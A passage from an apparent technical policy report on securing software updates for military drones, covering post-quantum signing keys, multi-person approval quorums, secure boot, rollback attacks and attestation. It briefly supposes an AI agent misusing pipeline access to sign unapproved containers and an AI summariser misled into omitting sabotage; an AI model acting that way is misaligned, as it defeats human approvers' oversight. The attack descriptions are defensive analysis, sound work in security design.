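| 15 | 32,768 | About 31 years | 16 weeks |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 1,000 years | About 10 years |

The army might sign separately for each drone if it wants an update to work only on the aircraft it was made for. If it signs only one weekly list of the hashes of all 20 components, even a tree of height 10, which provides 1,024 signatures, lasts almost 20 years. A pipeline that signs 20 components of a test build every night would use up the same tree in 51 days, so test builds need a separate key that operational drones do not accept.

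A taller tree makes little difference to the drone, since each extra level adds only 24 bytes to a signature in NSA's recommended version. The HSM does the extra work, because it must calculate every one-time key at the ceremony. In the most compact format, a tree of height 20 takes about seven billion hashes. The standard also allows trees of trees, which spread out this work, but NSA does not approve them.

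The HSM must track which one-time keys it has used, and this makes backups dangerous. Suppose officers back up the key after signature 400, and the HSM fails after signature 450. If they restore the backup, signing will resume at 401 and reuse 50 one-time keys. NSA requires national security systems to make LMS signatures in validated hardware, grants no waivers, and says that backup procedures must prevent this reuse. For the drones, the simplest solution is to create one LMS key in each of two HSMs at different sites and install both public keys at the factory. If one HSM fails, the army can sign with the other and doesn't need to restore a backup.

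The numbering also helps auditors, because each LMS signature carries its position and an auditor can compare positions with the list of approved releases. If the army has approved 450 files and a new signature has position 453, the auditor should ask what happened to the positions that match no approved file. The HSM may have skipped a few after a power cut, or somebody may have obtained unapproved signatures. An insider's unapproved signature shows up as a gap once the auditor sees a later signature.

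ML-DSA doesn't require the signer to track how many signatures a key has made, so its keys are as simple to back up as RSA keys. NSA considers it a reasonable choice for programs that sign at several sites or need more signatures than one hash tree can supply.

### Old RSA keys in old hardware

Weapons in service for decades may still check signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys, which the DoD no longer certifies. Several results in late 2026 made such keys less safe.

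In September, an Anthropic researcher used the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. Ivezic notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) that this was the second record in 16 days. Factoring the public number in an RSA key reveals the private key. By the usual rough formula for the best published method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. An army should assume that a hostile state can already factor a 1,024-bit number.

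Attackers may not need to factor an RSA modulus to forge signatures. In a September 28 note in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, Schneier (2026) describes researchers who forged 1,024-bit signatures without recovering the key. The work took 1,380 core-years, or about 50 days on 10,000 cores. The method dates from 2007 and applies only to RSA without padding, the extra formatting that normal systems add to a hash before signing it.

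In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to forge 1,024-bit RSA signatures and to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). The Russian-language *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that computation was reduced by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes four billion queries.

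If those queries are requests for signatures, the army can easily block the attack. An HSM that needs two officers' cards for each signature will never answer four billion requests, whereas one that answers 1,000 requests a second from a build server would answer them all in about 46 days. Limiting requests does not prevent factoring, however, because the attacker needs only the public key, which anyone can read from a captured drone.

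On December 2, the NSA and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The offices said the discoveries do not pose an immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA still urged military network owners to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. It did not name the affected systems (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Experts told Geller there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

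Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now depends on being able to change methods rather than on relying on any one of them. Changing methods is hardest when a key is fixed in a start-up chip. Suppose an older type of drone has a 1,024-bit RSA key in permanent memory. The army could send it a new bootloader that checks all later software with ML-DSA, but an attacker who can forge the old RSA signature can replace the bootloader and remove the new check.

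The secure remedy is to replace the chip, which means opening every aircraft. Until then, the army can make a forged file harder to deliver by disabling radio updates, loading software only through a cable at a guarded base, and having the ground station check an ML-DSA signature before it sends anything. These measures stop an outsider who has factored the key, but not an insider with a forged file, a cable and access to the hangar.

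New drones can avoid the problem if the start-up chip has room for spare keys of more than one type. If its permanent memory holds both an LMS key and the hash of an ML-DSA key, the army could switch off whichever method fails first. The switch-off command needs as much protection as the keys, since an attacker who has broken one method would want to disable the other.

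## Requiring several people to approve a release

Splitting control of the signing key requires several people to act before the drones accept a file, but those people may not understand the file or even be looking at the right one. Armed forces required two people for their most dangerous tasks long before they signed software, and the old nuclear rules are stricter than most of the new ones about people knowing what they are approving.

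### From nuclear weapons to software

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out the Two-Person Concept, which is meant to ensure that nobody acting alone can tamper with a nuclear weapon. Units mark "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Both must be trained, screened for reliability and assigned to the task. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", and must step in to stop one. For example, each technician must know enough to notice if the other connects the wrong cable.

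Under the same instruction, a unit must report a violation if someone in a no-lone zone had the chance to tamper with the weapon while alone, even if nothing happened. By that standard, any account in the drone program that can obtain a signature on its own would be a reportable violation, whether or not anybody had used it.

Other provisions restrict who may work with whom. Guards who control entry to a zone may not serve as the second person for someone inside it, and two people with only interim certification may not form a team. In a release process, the first rule would bar the administrators who create approvers' accounts from approving releases. The second would stop newly appointed officers from approving a release without an experienced colleague.

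The idea entered computing under the name "dual authorization". NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of safeguards for government systems, lists two-person control as another name for it. Under the catalog's rule for privileged commands, two authorized individuals must approve, but they need no other qualification. Under its rule for changes to selected system components, the two must also be qualified to tell whether a change correctly implements what was approved. If a drone program applied the rule for commands to its signing service, two officers who know nothing about flight software could approve every release, which the rule for component changes would prevent.

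The rule for commands is also optional. CSF Tools' *AC-3* lists it as "not part of any baseline", meaning that it is in none of the standard sets of safeguards that agencies start from.

NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, because two corrupt officers can then no longer count on being on duty together. Rotation also brings in people who know the software less well, but the army could limit this problem by rotating the duty among a small group of qualified people.

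### Who approves in practice

Several officials take part in a military release, and each decides something different. The most senior, the authorizing official, must approve a system before it starts operating, according to CSF Tools' *CA-6*. That approval covers the whole system, so the official may never see the altitude fix.

| Approver | What they decide | What they usually cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
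| Authorizing official | Whether the government accepts the security risk of running the system | Whether one particular change is safe |
| Program office | Whether the release meets its requirements, budget and schedule | Whether somebody has hidden something in it |
| Security manager | Whether the scans and records are in order | What the flight code does |
| Operational commander | Whether the unit can take the update now | Anything in the code |

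Normally, none of the four approvers has read the code. If the army wants an approver who can detect an incorrect act, it has to add one, such as the head of the independent verification team.

By contrast, the Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (September 2026) directs components to treat testing, security scanning and deployment as continuous activities, "not final gates", and to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. Its procedures do not require two people to approve a release, and one human can satisfy its rule on critical AI-generated changes.

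However, a program can delegate approval and still require several approvers, because the instruction only concerns how senior they are. A captain who has worked on flight control for five years is a better second approver than a general who has not, and more captains are available outside working hours.

### One manual gate out of eight

The Navy's RAISE 2.0 process (Rapid Assess and Incorporate Software Engineering) shows how few human decisions a military pipeline may contain. Teams build on a platform that already has an authorization, and each new application inherits that authorization instead of getting its own. According to Anchore, which sells tools for the process, the Navy published the RAISE 2.0 guide in November 2022, and the guide covers only applications delivered in containers. RAISE could therefore cover the drones' ground-station software but not their flight firmware.

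Every application has to pass eight security gates:

| Gate | Check | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan of the source code for known types of weakness | Software |
| 2 | List of all components | Software |
| 3 | Search for passwords and keys left in the code | Software |
| 4 | Scan of the container for published vulnerabilities | Software |
| 5 | Simulated attacks on the running application | Software |
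| 6 | Security manager's review | **A person** |
| 7 | Signing | Software |
| 8 | Storage in a protected repository | Software |

The *RAISE 2.0 RPOC Walkthrough Guide* lists Gate 6 as the only manual gate, but it is not a Navy document and gets the meaning of RAISE wrong. *RAISE 2.0*, a draft application for certifying a pipeline, also has a single human gate and cites the Navy's guide, but it is on the same website as the walkthrough, so it adds little independent support. Anchore's description matches on Gates 2, 3 and 4. There is probably only one manual gate, though a program should confirm this against the Navy's own text.

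The order of the steps also matters, as the draft application shows. In that pipeline, the security manager reviews the results of the first four gates. After the approval, software stores, signs and deploys the container, and the simulated attacks begin only after deployment. The application is therefore already running if the attacks reveal a serious weakness, which the team then records for repair.

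The signing key is stored with the pipeline's other secrets, so an insider or an AI agent with read access to them could sign a container that the security manager had never seen.

Even the human approval step may need only one person. The draft lists the security manager and the security team as "required" reviewers on GitHub, but GitHub normally lets a job proceed once any one of the listed reviewers approves it. Under that rule, listing more reviewers gives an attacker more people to target without increasing the number of approvals needed.

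### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose five people can approve a drone release: the four officials in the earlier table and the head of the verifiers. The drones accept a release if any three of the five have signed it. Suppose also that each person has a 2% chance of being under an attacker's control, through bribery, blackmail or a stolen card and PIN. These figures are invented, since nobody has published real ones, but they show which choices matter.

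If the five chances are independent, the attacker gets a malicious release approved whenever three or more approvers are compromised. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, and five ways to choose four:

exactly three: 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² ≈ 0.0000768

exactly four: 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 ≈ 0.0000008

all five: 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.000000003

The total probability is about 0.00008, or 1 in 13,000. With a single approver, the attacker would have a 1 in 50 chance, so the quorum looks about 250 times safer.

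Now add a 1% chance of one event that subverts all five approvers at once, such as a break-in at the server that shows them what they are signing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The attacker's chance becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00008 ≈ 0.0101

The risk is now about 130 times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared event. The next table shows that raising the number of required approvals barely changes the risk. Its last column assumes that the army can reach each approver 90% of the time.

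| Approvals needed, out of five | Attacker succeeds, if approvers are independent | Attacker succeeds, with a 1% shared event | Enough approvers reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 10.5% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 1.38% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 1.01% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.00008% | 1.00% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 1.00% | 59.0% |

With weekly releases, a three-of-five rule would leave the army short of approvers about once every two years. A five-of-five rule would leave it short in about 21 weeks of every year and, once the shared event is counted, would lower the attacker's chance by less than one hundredth of a percentage point compared with three-of-five. Cutting the shared event from 1% to 0.1% would help far more, reducing the total risk to about 0.11%. Absences can also share a cause, such as a network failure or an attack on a headquarters, which could make all five approvers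 unreachable on the day the army most needs a fix.

### Why a quorum can outvote the person who noticed

So far we have assumed that honest approvers refuse every malicious release. Suppose instead that all five approvers are honest, but each has a 30% chance of noticing the four lines that shut down the motors. A single approver would then let the release through 70% of the time.

If the program office asks all five approvers but needs only three approvals, the release goes through whenever at least three of them miss the lines. This happens 84% of the time, which is more often than a single approver would miss them. An approver who notices the lines is outvoted, or an impatient program manager gets the third signature from someone else.

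If one objection is enough to hold the release, the lines get through only when all five miss them, which happens 17% of the time. The army should therefore require three approvals to release the software, but stop and investigate if even one approver objects. A compromised approver could use this rule to delay an urgent fix, but the army would see the delay and could ask for the reason. An objection should stand until someone qualified to assess it has answered it in writing.

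Even 17% is optimistic, because people who read the same test report tend to miss the same things. The five officials also differ in skill, and under a plain three-of-five rule, the program manager, the security manager and the commander could approve a release without the only approver who has examined the code.

A rule based on roles avoids this. The army could require one approval each from verification, security and operations, and give each role two people who can act for it. With the same invented figures, and no shared event, an attacker would need to control someone in every role:

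(1 − 0.98²)³ = 0.0396³ ≈ 0.00006

That is slightly safer than requiring any three of five, because the attacker can no longer pick the three easiest targets. All three roles would have someone reachable 97% of the time. There would be a few more delays than under the three-of-five rule, but the army could reduce them by training a third person for each role.

### Bybit and the shared screen

The largest theft on record from a multi-party approval system was a common-cause failure. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a wallet at Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The wallet released funds only when several employees had signed with separate hardware devices.

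The signers prepared and checked transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe. The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and changed the page's code so that it behaved differently for Bybit's wallet. The employees saw a routine transfer between two of the exchange's wallets, but the data sent to their devices replaced the program that ran the wallet with one the attackers controlled. The attackers restored the original page within minutes of the theft. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

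Every signature on the malicious transaction was genuine, so the thieves did not need to steal a key or bribe an employee. A higher quorum would have added more genuine signatures to the same transaction. The signing devices had their own screens, but these showed technical data that was hard to interpret, so the signers relied on the web page.

The same attack would work on the drones if one server showed all the approvers a description of the altitude fix but sent their devices the hash of another file. A trusted screen that shows only the hash helps little, since nobody can recognize firmware from 64 characters. Each approver needs a second copy of the hash that did not come from that server. The head of the verifiers can take it from the file the team examined, the security manager from the independent rebuild, and the commander from a test drone that has flown with the new firmware.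 To substitute another file undetected, an attacker would then also have to tamper with all three sources.

### Approvers who read the same AI summary

An AI-written summary can fail in the same way as Safe's web page. Approvers will want such summaries because the amount of evidence is growing. The Department of War requires machine-readable evidence of the components, build integrity and security of all software on its networks. A commander cannot read a list of 3,000 components or the raw output of four scanners, so something has to condense them into a page of English.

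If the same model writes that page for everyone, all five approvals depend on one model's account of the release. Anything that can mislead an AI code reviewer could also make the model leave out the motor shutdown. All five approvers would then read that the release corrects altitude in strong wind, and approve it. Their approvals would arguably satisfy the instruction's requirement for human approval, since its text sets no minimum for how closely the human must look.

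Linking each statement to its underlying evidence would let approvers check a few statements at random. This would expose false statements but not omissions, such as leaving out the motor shutdown. Giving the approvers different evidence is safer. The verifier reads the code, the security manager checks the hashes and build records with ordinary software, and the commander watches the test flight. Any of them can still use an AI model to look for problems, as long as they also check their own evidence when the model's summary reports none.

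An AI agent should not count as an approver. NIST describes the two people who authorize a change as individuals accountable for it, and an agent cannot be held accountable under military law.

### Digital escorts and the skill to object

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the DoD. These engineers were not allowed to work on the systems directly, so an engineer would describe the task and supply the commands, and a "digital escort", a US citizen with a security clearance, would paste them in.

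Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. Some were former military personnel with little programming experience, in jobs that paid little more than the minimum wage. One escort told ProPublica that escorts could not tell whether commands were malicious, so they had to trust the engineers. Microsoft replied that it had further safeguards, including an internal review of requests. ProPublica did not report any sabotage, but within days of its report Microsoft announced that engineers in China would no longer support the DoD's cloud systems.

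This arrangement met the usual formal tests because it involved two people, one of them had a clearance, and nothing reached the system without that person's action. It would still have failed the nuclear rule. Under the U.S. Air Force instruction, someone who does not qualify for a Two-Person team may enter a no-lone zone only with a full team as escort, and escorts should be able to detect incorrect acts. The escorts' clearances in this arrangement were evidence of loyalty but did not show that they could read a script.

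The case is poor evidence about how often an escort would miss an attack, because nobody is known to have tried one. The army can test its approvers the same way as its code reviewers, by planting harmless faults such as a test report for the wrong version. An approver who notices none of them should get more training or a different job.

### Sagan's argument against adding people

In a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued against automatically adding another check when one fails. Many people at the time wanted more guards at nuclear sites because of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sagan described three ways in which extra guards can make a site less secure.

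One problem is common-cause failure, particularly from an insider. Each new guard is another armed person with access who might be working for the enemy. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her. If each guard has a 2% chance of being a traitor, a made-up figure, a group of five includes at least one traitor 9.6% of the time, and a group of ten does 18% of the time.

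Another problem is shirking. People take less care when they believe someone else is also checking. Suppose an approver working alone catches half of all sabotage, but each of three approvers catches only 20%. Even if any one objection stops the release, the three together catch 49%, slightly less than the single approver.

The last is overcompensation, in which an organization that feels safer takes more risks. A program office that requires three signatures on every drone release may decide that it can shorten the flight tests. The extra approvers would then make releases faster but no safer.

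Part of this argument applies less to approvers than to guards. Each added guard increases the danger because a guard with a rifle can do harm alone, whereas an approver under a three-of-five rule can do nothing alone except object. The insider problem returns if approvers also have other powers, such as administrator rights or access to the signing service, or if the program adds approvers without raising the number of approvals required. If three approvals are still required, expanding the list from five people to ten raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.008% to about 0.09%, even if all ten are independent.

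The political scientist Martin Landau took an earlier, more favorable view of redundancy. In 1969 he argued that overlapping parts can make an organization more reliable than any one part, as long as the parts fail independently. Sagan's examples mostly show what happens when parts fail together, so the two disagree more about how often real organizations achieve independence than about the principle.

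The best evidence that a group of checkers can stay alert comes from US aircraft carriers, which Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied in the 1980s. Many people watch each landing, and even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority and duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. But everyone can see when the deck isn't clear for landing, and the consequences follow within seconds, which keeps people alert. Approvers of drone software may go years without seeing any sabotage, so shirking is a more serious risk among them than among a deck crew. Planting faults for them to find is one of the few ways to keep them looking.

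### Emergencies and wartime speed

Every approval rule must cover emergencies, such as when the enemy starts jamming the drones and a fix is ready but two approvers cannot be reached. Official guidance on emergencies has become stricter. Under the older wording of the dual-authorization rule, in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, organizations do not require dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The current version asks them only to consider the risk of requiring it in such cases.

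NIST also describes an audited override, which lets people in defined roles bypass an access control under defined conditions, such as a threat to human life. The audit record helps investigators only after the drones have received the file. The override sets a lower limit on the system's risk. If one officer can use it alone, and that officer has a 2% chance of being compromised, the attacker's chance of success is at least 2%, however many people have to approve an ordinary release.

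In an emergency, lowering the quorum would be better than removing it. Going from three approvals to two raises the attacker's chance from 1.01% to 1.38%, including the 1% shared event. The army could accept that for a few days if the emergency rule expired automatically and the missing approver reviewed the release afterwards. The verifier's approval should be the last one waived, because it is the only one based on the code.

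Someone has to decide what counts as an emergency. The U.S. Air Force allows units to depart from the Two-Person Concept when there is an immediate threat to people's safety or to the security of a weapon, and states that war plan exercises do not qualify. By that standard, a late software delivery would not qualify either. An attacker may also create the emergency, for example by planting a fault that crashes a few drones and then offering the fix. A fix for a sudden, unexplained failure therefore deserves more suspicion than a routine update.

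Approving changes in advance can remove much of the pressure. Approvers could examine ten sets of radio frequencies in peacetime, and a commander could then switch between them within minutes without a new approval. This works for changes that somebody foresaw. Other changes are limited by the approvers' time. If a proper examination takes four hours, weekly releases take up about a tenth of an approver's working week, and daily releases take up half. An army that wants daily updates in wartime therefore has to train more approvers or release most updates, such as those to maintenance screens, without their approval.

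### Vetoes for vendors and allies

Anyone whose approval is necessary can also withhold it. For the drones, the candidates are the army that flies them, the vendor that wrote the software and an ally that has bought the same aircraft. Because the drones can check separate signatures, the army can choose almost any combination:

| Signatures the army's drones require | Who can release alone | Who can block alone |
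|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Army | Army | Army |
| Army and vendor | Nobody | Army or vendor |
| Any two of army, vendor and ally | Nobody | Nobody |
| Army, plus either vendor or ally | Nobody | Army |

Vendor-only signing is convenient and common in consumer products, but it lets a compromised vendor change the whole fleet. Requiring both the army and the vendor to sign prevents this, but the vendor could then block a release by refusing to sign during a price dispute or by going out of business. If any two parties can approve a release, the vendor and the ally could together change the army's weapons against its wishes. The last rule, which requires the army and either the vendor or the ally to sign, suits the army best because it can choose its co-signer and neither of the others can change a drone without it.

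This question reached the courts in 2026, when Anthropic sued after the DoD labeled it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its Claude models. The government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during operations. Anthropic answered in a court filing that it could not do so once the model was running on the military's systems, and that any update needed the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

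If that description is right, Anthropic could not withdraw the old version, though it could withhold a new one. The government could refuse an update but not write its own. This arrangement addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown but does less about the fear of altered behavior, because an official who approves new weights cannot tell what they will do by inspecting them. Unless the government had tested the new version thoroughly itself, its approval would resemble a digital escort's.

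An ally's signature is useful only if the ally checks something before signing. An ally with its own laboratory could rebuild the firmware and examine it with different people and tools, which makes a shared failure less likely than with two offices of the same army. It would need the source code, which the army may not want to share. Trusting allies this much has a precedent in nuclear weapons security. At allied bases where US units keep custody of the weapons, the Air Force instruction lets foreign nationals serve on Two-Person teams and requires the host nation to screen them through an equivalent program.

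The ally's own drones should require the ally's signature plus one other, just as the army's drones require the army's signature plus one other. Otherwise the army, or an attacker inside its release process, could change or ground another country's aircraft. Under this rule the two fleets may run different versions, which makes joint operations harder, but a release that grounds one fleet would not automatically ground the other.

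## Verifying software on the weapon itself

Requiring signatures from the army and a co-signer protects the fleet only if every drone rejects any file that lacks either one. The drone has to check the signatures itself in the moments after power-on, when an attacker may control the ground station, the update server or even the storage chip that holds its software. It therefore needs a root of trust, a component that is assumed to be correct and from which all its other checks start.

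### From power-on to takeoff

In many processors the root of trust has two parts that nobody can change after manufacture. The boot ROM is a small program that the chipmaker builds into the silicon. The fuses are tiny links that the drone factory can burn through once to store a number permanently. In the drones, this number is the hash of the army's public key. The drone can keep the key itself in ordinary storage beside the software, because a replacement key's hash would not match the one in the fuses.

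When an operator switches on a drone, it starts in this order:

1. The processor runs the boot ROM, because its circuits fix where it begins.
2. The boot ROM copies the bootloader, its signature and the public key from the storage chip into memory inside the processor.
3. It hashes the public key and compares the result with the fuses.
4. It checks the signature on the bootloader with that key, and runs the bootloader only if the signature is valid.
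5. The bootloader checks the weapon-control firmware, the other flight firmware, the recognition weights with their label list, and the settings files.
6. If a check fails, the drone tries a spare copy of the software, or stays on the ground and reports the fault.

Without the copying in step 2, the boot ROM would check the bootloader in the storage chip and then read it again to run it. An attacker could exploit this by replacing the chip with a device that supplies the genuine file on the first read and a malicious one on the second.

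Every startup stage has to check everything it loads. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), which covers PCs and servers, describes fast-start modes in which a computer may skip checking files that it uses often or that have not changed. It also describes BootHole, a flaw in a signed loader that many Linux computers use. An attacker could take control of the loader by having it read a malformed settings file. A drone has few enough files to check all of them at every start, including the settings.

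The boot ROM in many chips can check only one signature. The bootloader is ordinary software, so engineers can program it to require signatures from both the army and the vendor before it runs the flight firmware. But an insider who can use the single key that signs bootloaders could install one that skips this check. The bootloader therefore needs a threshold signature, unless the boot ROM can check several signatures.

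### Test keys in finished products

The chain also fails if the factory installs the wrong key. This happened to several PC and server makers in a case researchers named PKfail. UEFI, the standard for how most PCs start, puts a "platform key" at the top of its key hierarchy. Whoever holds the private half can change which other keys the computer trusts.

Firmware suppliers give computer makers test keys for development, which the makers should replace before sale. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), many products shipped with the test keys still in place. The keys' certificates often contained the words "DO NOT TRUST", but no program in the process checked for those words. Fujitsu and Supermicro confirmed affected products, and Intel replied that it no longer supported its products on the list. Phoenix, a firmware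 supplier, said that every independent firmware vendor had at some time had a customer who failed to replace test keys.

A private platform key had also leaked onto GitHub in 2022, according to TechSpot. An attacker who has such a key and can reach a computer's firmware settings can make secure boot accept malware while the computer still appears protected.

PC makers could replace the bad keys with an update, but a drone factory that burns the hash of a test key into fuses may have to replace the processor. The factory therefore needs a test that does not depend on anybody reading a label. An inspector could check that each new drone rejects an unsigned file, a file signed with an unrelated key and a file signed with the development key. The unsigned file would also expose a drone on which the factory forgot to enable secure boot, since many processors ship with it disabled so that engineers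 can load test programs.

### Old software with a valid signature

A file's signature stays valid after somebody finds a flaw in the file, so an attacker might try to reinstall an old, signed version that has a known flaw. This is called a rollback attack. For example, the attacker might reinstall last year's flight firmware on a drone because it had a fault that let a radio message take control of the aircraft.

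BlackLotus, malware that criminals advertised on hacking forums, used an old signed boot loader to get past secure boot on Windows PCs. Microsoft had fixed a flaw in the loader in January 2022, but computers still trusted the older versions. NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) explains that an attacker who already controlled the operating system could replace the new loader with an old signed one and restart the computer. The flaw let the attacker remove the secure boot rules, and BlackLotus then added its own key to the trusted ones, so the computer accepted the malware's signature when it checked signatures at later starts.

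UEFI has a deny list for this purpose. When WeLiveSecurity's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) was published in March, the list did not include the vulnerable loaders. NSA advised against relying on the list because its memory could not hold all of them, and an attacker could switch to one that was missing. Adding entries could also stop old recovery disks from working. Patches and new checks in the loader eventually dealt with the threat.

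A version counter solves the memory problem for a fleet with one publisher. Each release carries a security version number, and the drone stores the lowest number it will accept. If the army finds a dangerous flaw in version 6 and fixes it in version 7, it raises the minimum to 7, and that one number blocks every earlier release. The drone can store the minimum in fuses by burning one more each time the number goes up. Nobody can restore a burned fuse, so the minimum can't go back down.

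But a drone with 64 fuses would run out in 64 weeks if the program raised the minimum version at every weekly release. The program should raise the minimum only when an older version has become dangerous. It should also wait until the new version has flown successfully, because a faulty update could otherwise leave the drone with no working version it can run.

The Update Framework's *Security* describes a fast-forward attack, in which an attacker raises a version number so far that every genuine update looks old. An attacker could do the same to the counter, and on a drone that stores it in fuses, the damage would be permanent. The bootloader should therefore require the full set of signatures before it raises the minimum version, and reject any implausibly large jump.

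As a stricter remedy, NSA set some of its own computers to trust only certificates and hashes it had chosen. This blocked BlackLotus, BootHole and similar attacks before anyone had discovered them. NSA considered it too much work for most organizations, which run many kinds of software from many suppliers. The army has one type of drone with a short list of files, so trusting only its own keys would be much less work.

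### Measured boot and remote attestation

Secure boot checks the software on the drone, but it does not give the ground station a reliable way to confirm the result, because a drone that has been tampered with could still transmit "all checks passed". Measured boot creates a record that the drone's software cannot rewrite. Each boot stage sends the hash of the next stage's file to a protected register before starting that stage. The register combines the new hash with the value it already holds.

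A toy version shows how this works. Suppose the register starts at 0, and the bootloader, firmware and weights have the hashes 4, 7 and 2. For each file, the chip multiplies the old value by 10, adds the file's hash, squares the result, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder:

(0 × 10 + 4)² = 16, which leaves a remainder of 16.

(16 × 10 + 7)² = 27,889, which leaves a remainder of 50.

(50 × 10 + 2)² = 252,004, which leaves a remainder of 95.

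If someone has altered the firmware so that its hash is 8, the register ends at 8 instead of 95. The firmware's hash goes into the register before the firmware runs, and software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so malicious firmware cannot remove its own hash. In this simplified example, an attacker could easily work out a later entry that brings the register back to 95. Real chips prevent this by using a hash function such as SHA-256.

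Remote attestation lets a ground station check the record. The station sends the drone a random number, and the drone's security hardware signs that number together with the register, using a key that never leaves the hardware. The station then checks the signature and compares the register's value with the one for the approved release. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier valid report. Each drone needs its own key, or an enemy who extracted the key from one captured aircraft could forge reports from all 2,000.

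| Check | Who learns the result | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The drone | An accepted key signed each file | A file that somebody signed without approval |
| Version counter | The drone | No file is older than the minimum | Flaws in newer versions |
| Measured boot | Nobody, until someone asks | Which files started, and in what order | Changes in memory after startup |
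| Remote attestation | The ground station or headquarters | This drone started exactly these files | The same changes, and malicious code in an approved file |

Attestation adds protection against an insider who obtains an unapproved signature. Suppose someone with access to the signing service signs unapproved firmware for ten drones. Secure boot accepts it, but the drones report a value that matches no approved release. This check works only if the list of approved values comes from the approvers and not from the signing service, which the insider might also control.

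An attestation report does not by itself stop compromised software from running. According to NSA, the security chip in a PC can detect the BlackLotus malware but not prevent it. BlackLotus writes its files after the chip has recorded the current startup, so the infection shows up only at the next restart. A network that requires attestation can then keep the computer out. Similarly, a ground station could withhold mission data until a drone has sent a report that passes its checks, over a cable if the unit is keeping radio silence.

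An organization can also assume it has both protections when it has only one. NSA warns that some administrators believe attestation or disk encryption guarantees that secure boot is on, even though these features and secure boot can work independently.

### A separate chip or the processor itself

The hardware that keeps these records can be part of the main processor or a separate security chip. PCs often use a separate chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

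| | Inside the processor | Separate chip |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking bad software | Can refuse to run it | A TPM only records; some other chips hold the processor still until they have checked its storage |
| Physical attack | No exposed wires between the check and the processor | Someone who opens the drone can tap or alter the connection |
| Version counters | Usually a limited number of fuses | Rewritable protected memory, so many more steps |
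| Supplier | The processor's maker | Can be a different company |
| Repairing a flaw | May need a new processor | May need only a new chip |

A TPM records whatever hashes the processor sends, so malicious code that runs first can send the hashes of the genuine files. The best arrangement for the drones is probably to combine fuses and a boot ROM, which refuse bad software, with a separate chip that holds the attestation key and the counters.

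EntrySign, a flaw in AMD processors that Google researchers disclosed in early 2025, shows the risk of relying on a check inside the processor. Microcode is the low-level program that tells a processor how to carry out its instructions. AMD's processors are supposed to accept new microcode only if it has a valid signature. SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections* reports that the code in read-only memory verified those signatures improperly, so an attacker with administrator rights on the machine could load malicious microcode.

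The cause was a basic cryptographic mistake. A signature check needs a hash function, but according to the security mailing list Openwall (2025), AMD had used CMAC, which calculates a checksum from a file and a secret key. CMAC is safe only against people who lack the key, because anyone who has it can adjust a malicious file until its checksum matches that of a genuine one.

The key was not secret either. Openwall's *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that an old processor used the example key from a NIST publication, and that AMD kept the same key until at least its Zen 4 generation. One contributor to the mailing list suggested that AMD had not realized the key's secrecy would matter. Even a random key would have been a weak defense, because anyone who extracted it from one processor could have attacked every processor that shared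 it.

The flaw affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a complete fix needs new startup firmware from each computer's manufacturer. Computers without it cannot verify AMD's new signature format, so the newest microcode they can load is the last release in the old format, from October 2025. A drone that misses a change of signature format could also be unable to install later updates, so the army should keep every intermediate update that an old drone needs to catch up.

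A boot ROM is small, often no more than a few thousand lines of code. The army should have independent cryptographers review it before the chipmaker produces the processor, because the code cannot be changed afterward.

### Updates from a server that may be hostile

Secure boot examines files already on the drone. An update system also has to decide which new files to fetch, and a hostile server can do damage with genuine ones. The Update Framework (TUF), a free design for update systems, deals with this by signing information about the files. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* lists four required roles, each with its own keys:

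- Root lists the keys for all the roles and how many of them must sign.
- Targets lists the name, size and hash of each file.
- Snapshot lists which versions of the target lists belong together.
- Timestamp names the newest snapshot, and its key signs again at short intervals.

Every signed list has a version number and an expiry date. The next table applies them to the drones.

| Attack | What a hostile server does | How the drone detects or limits it |
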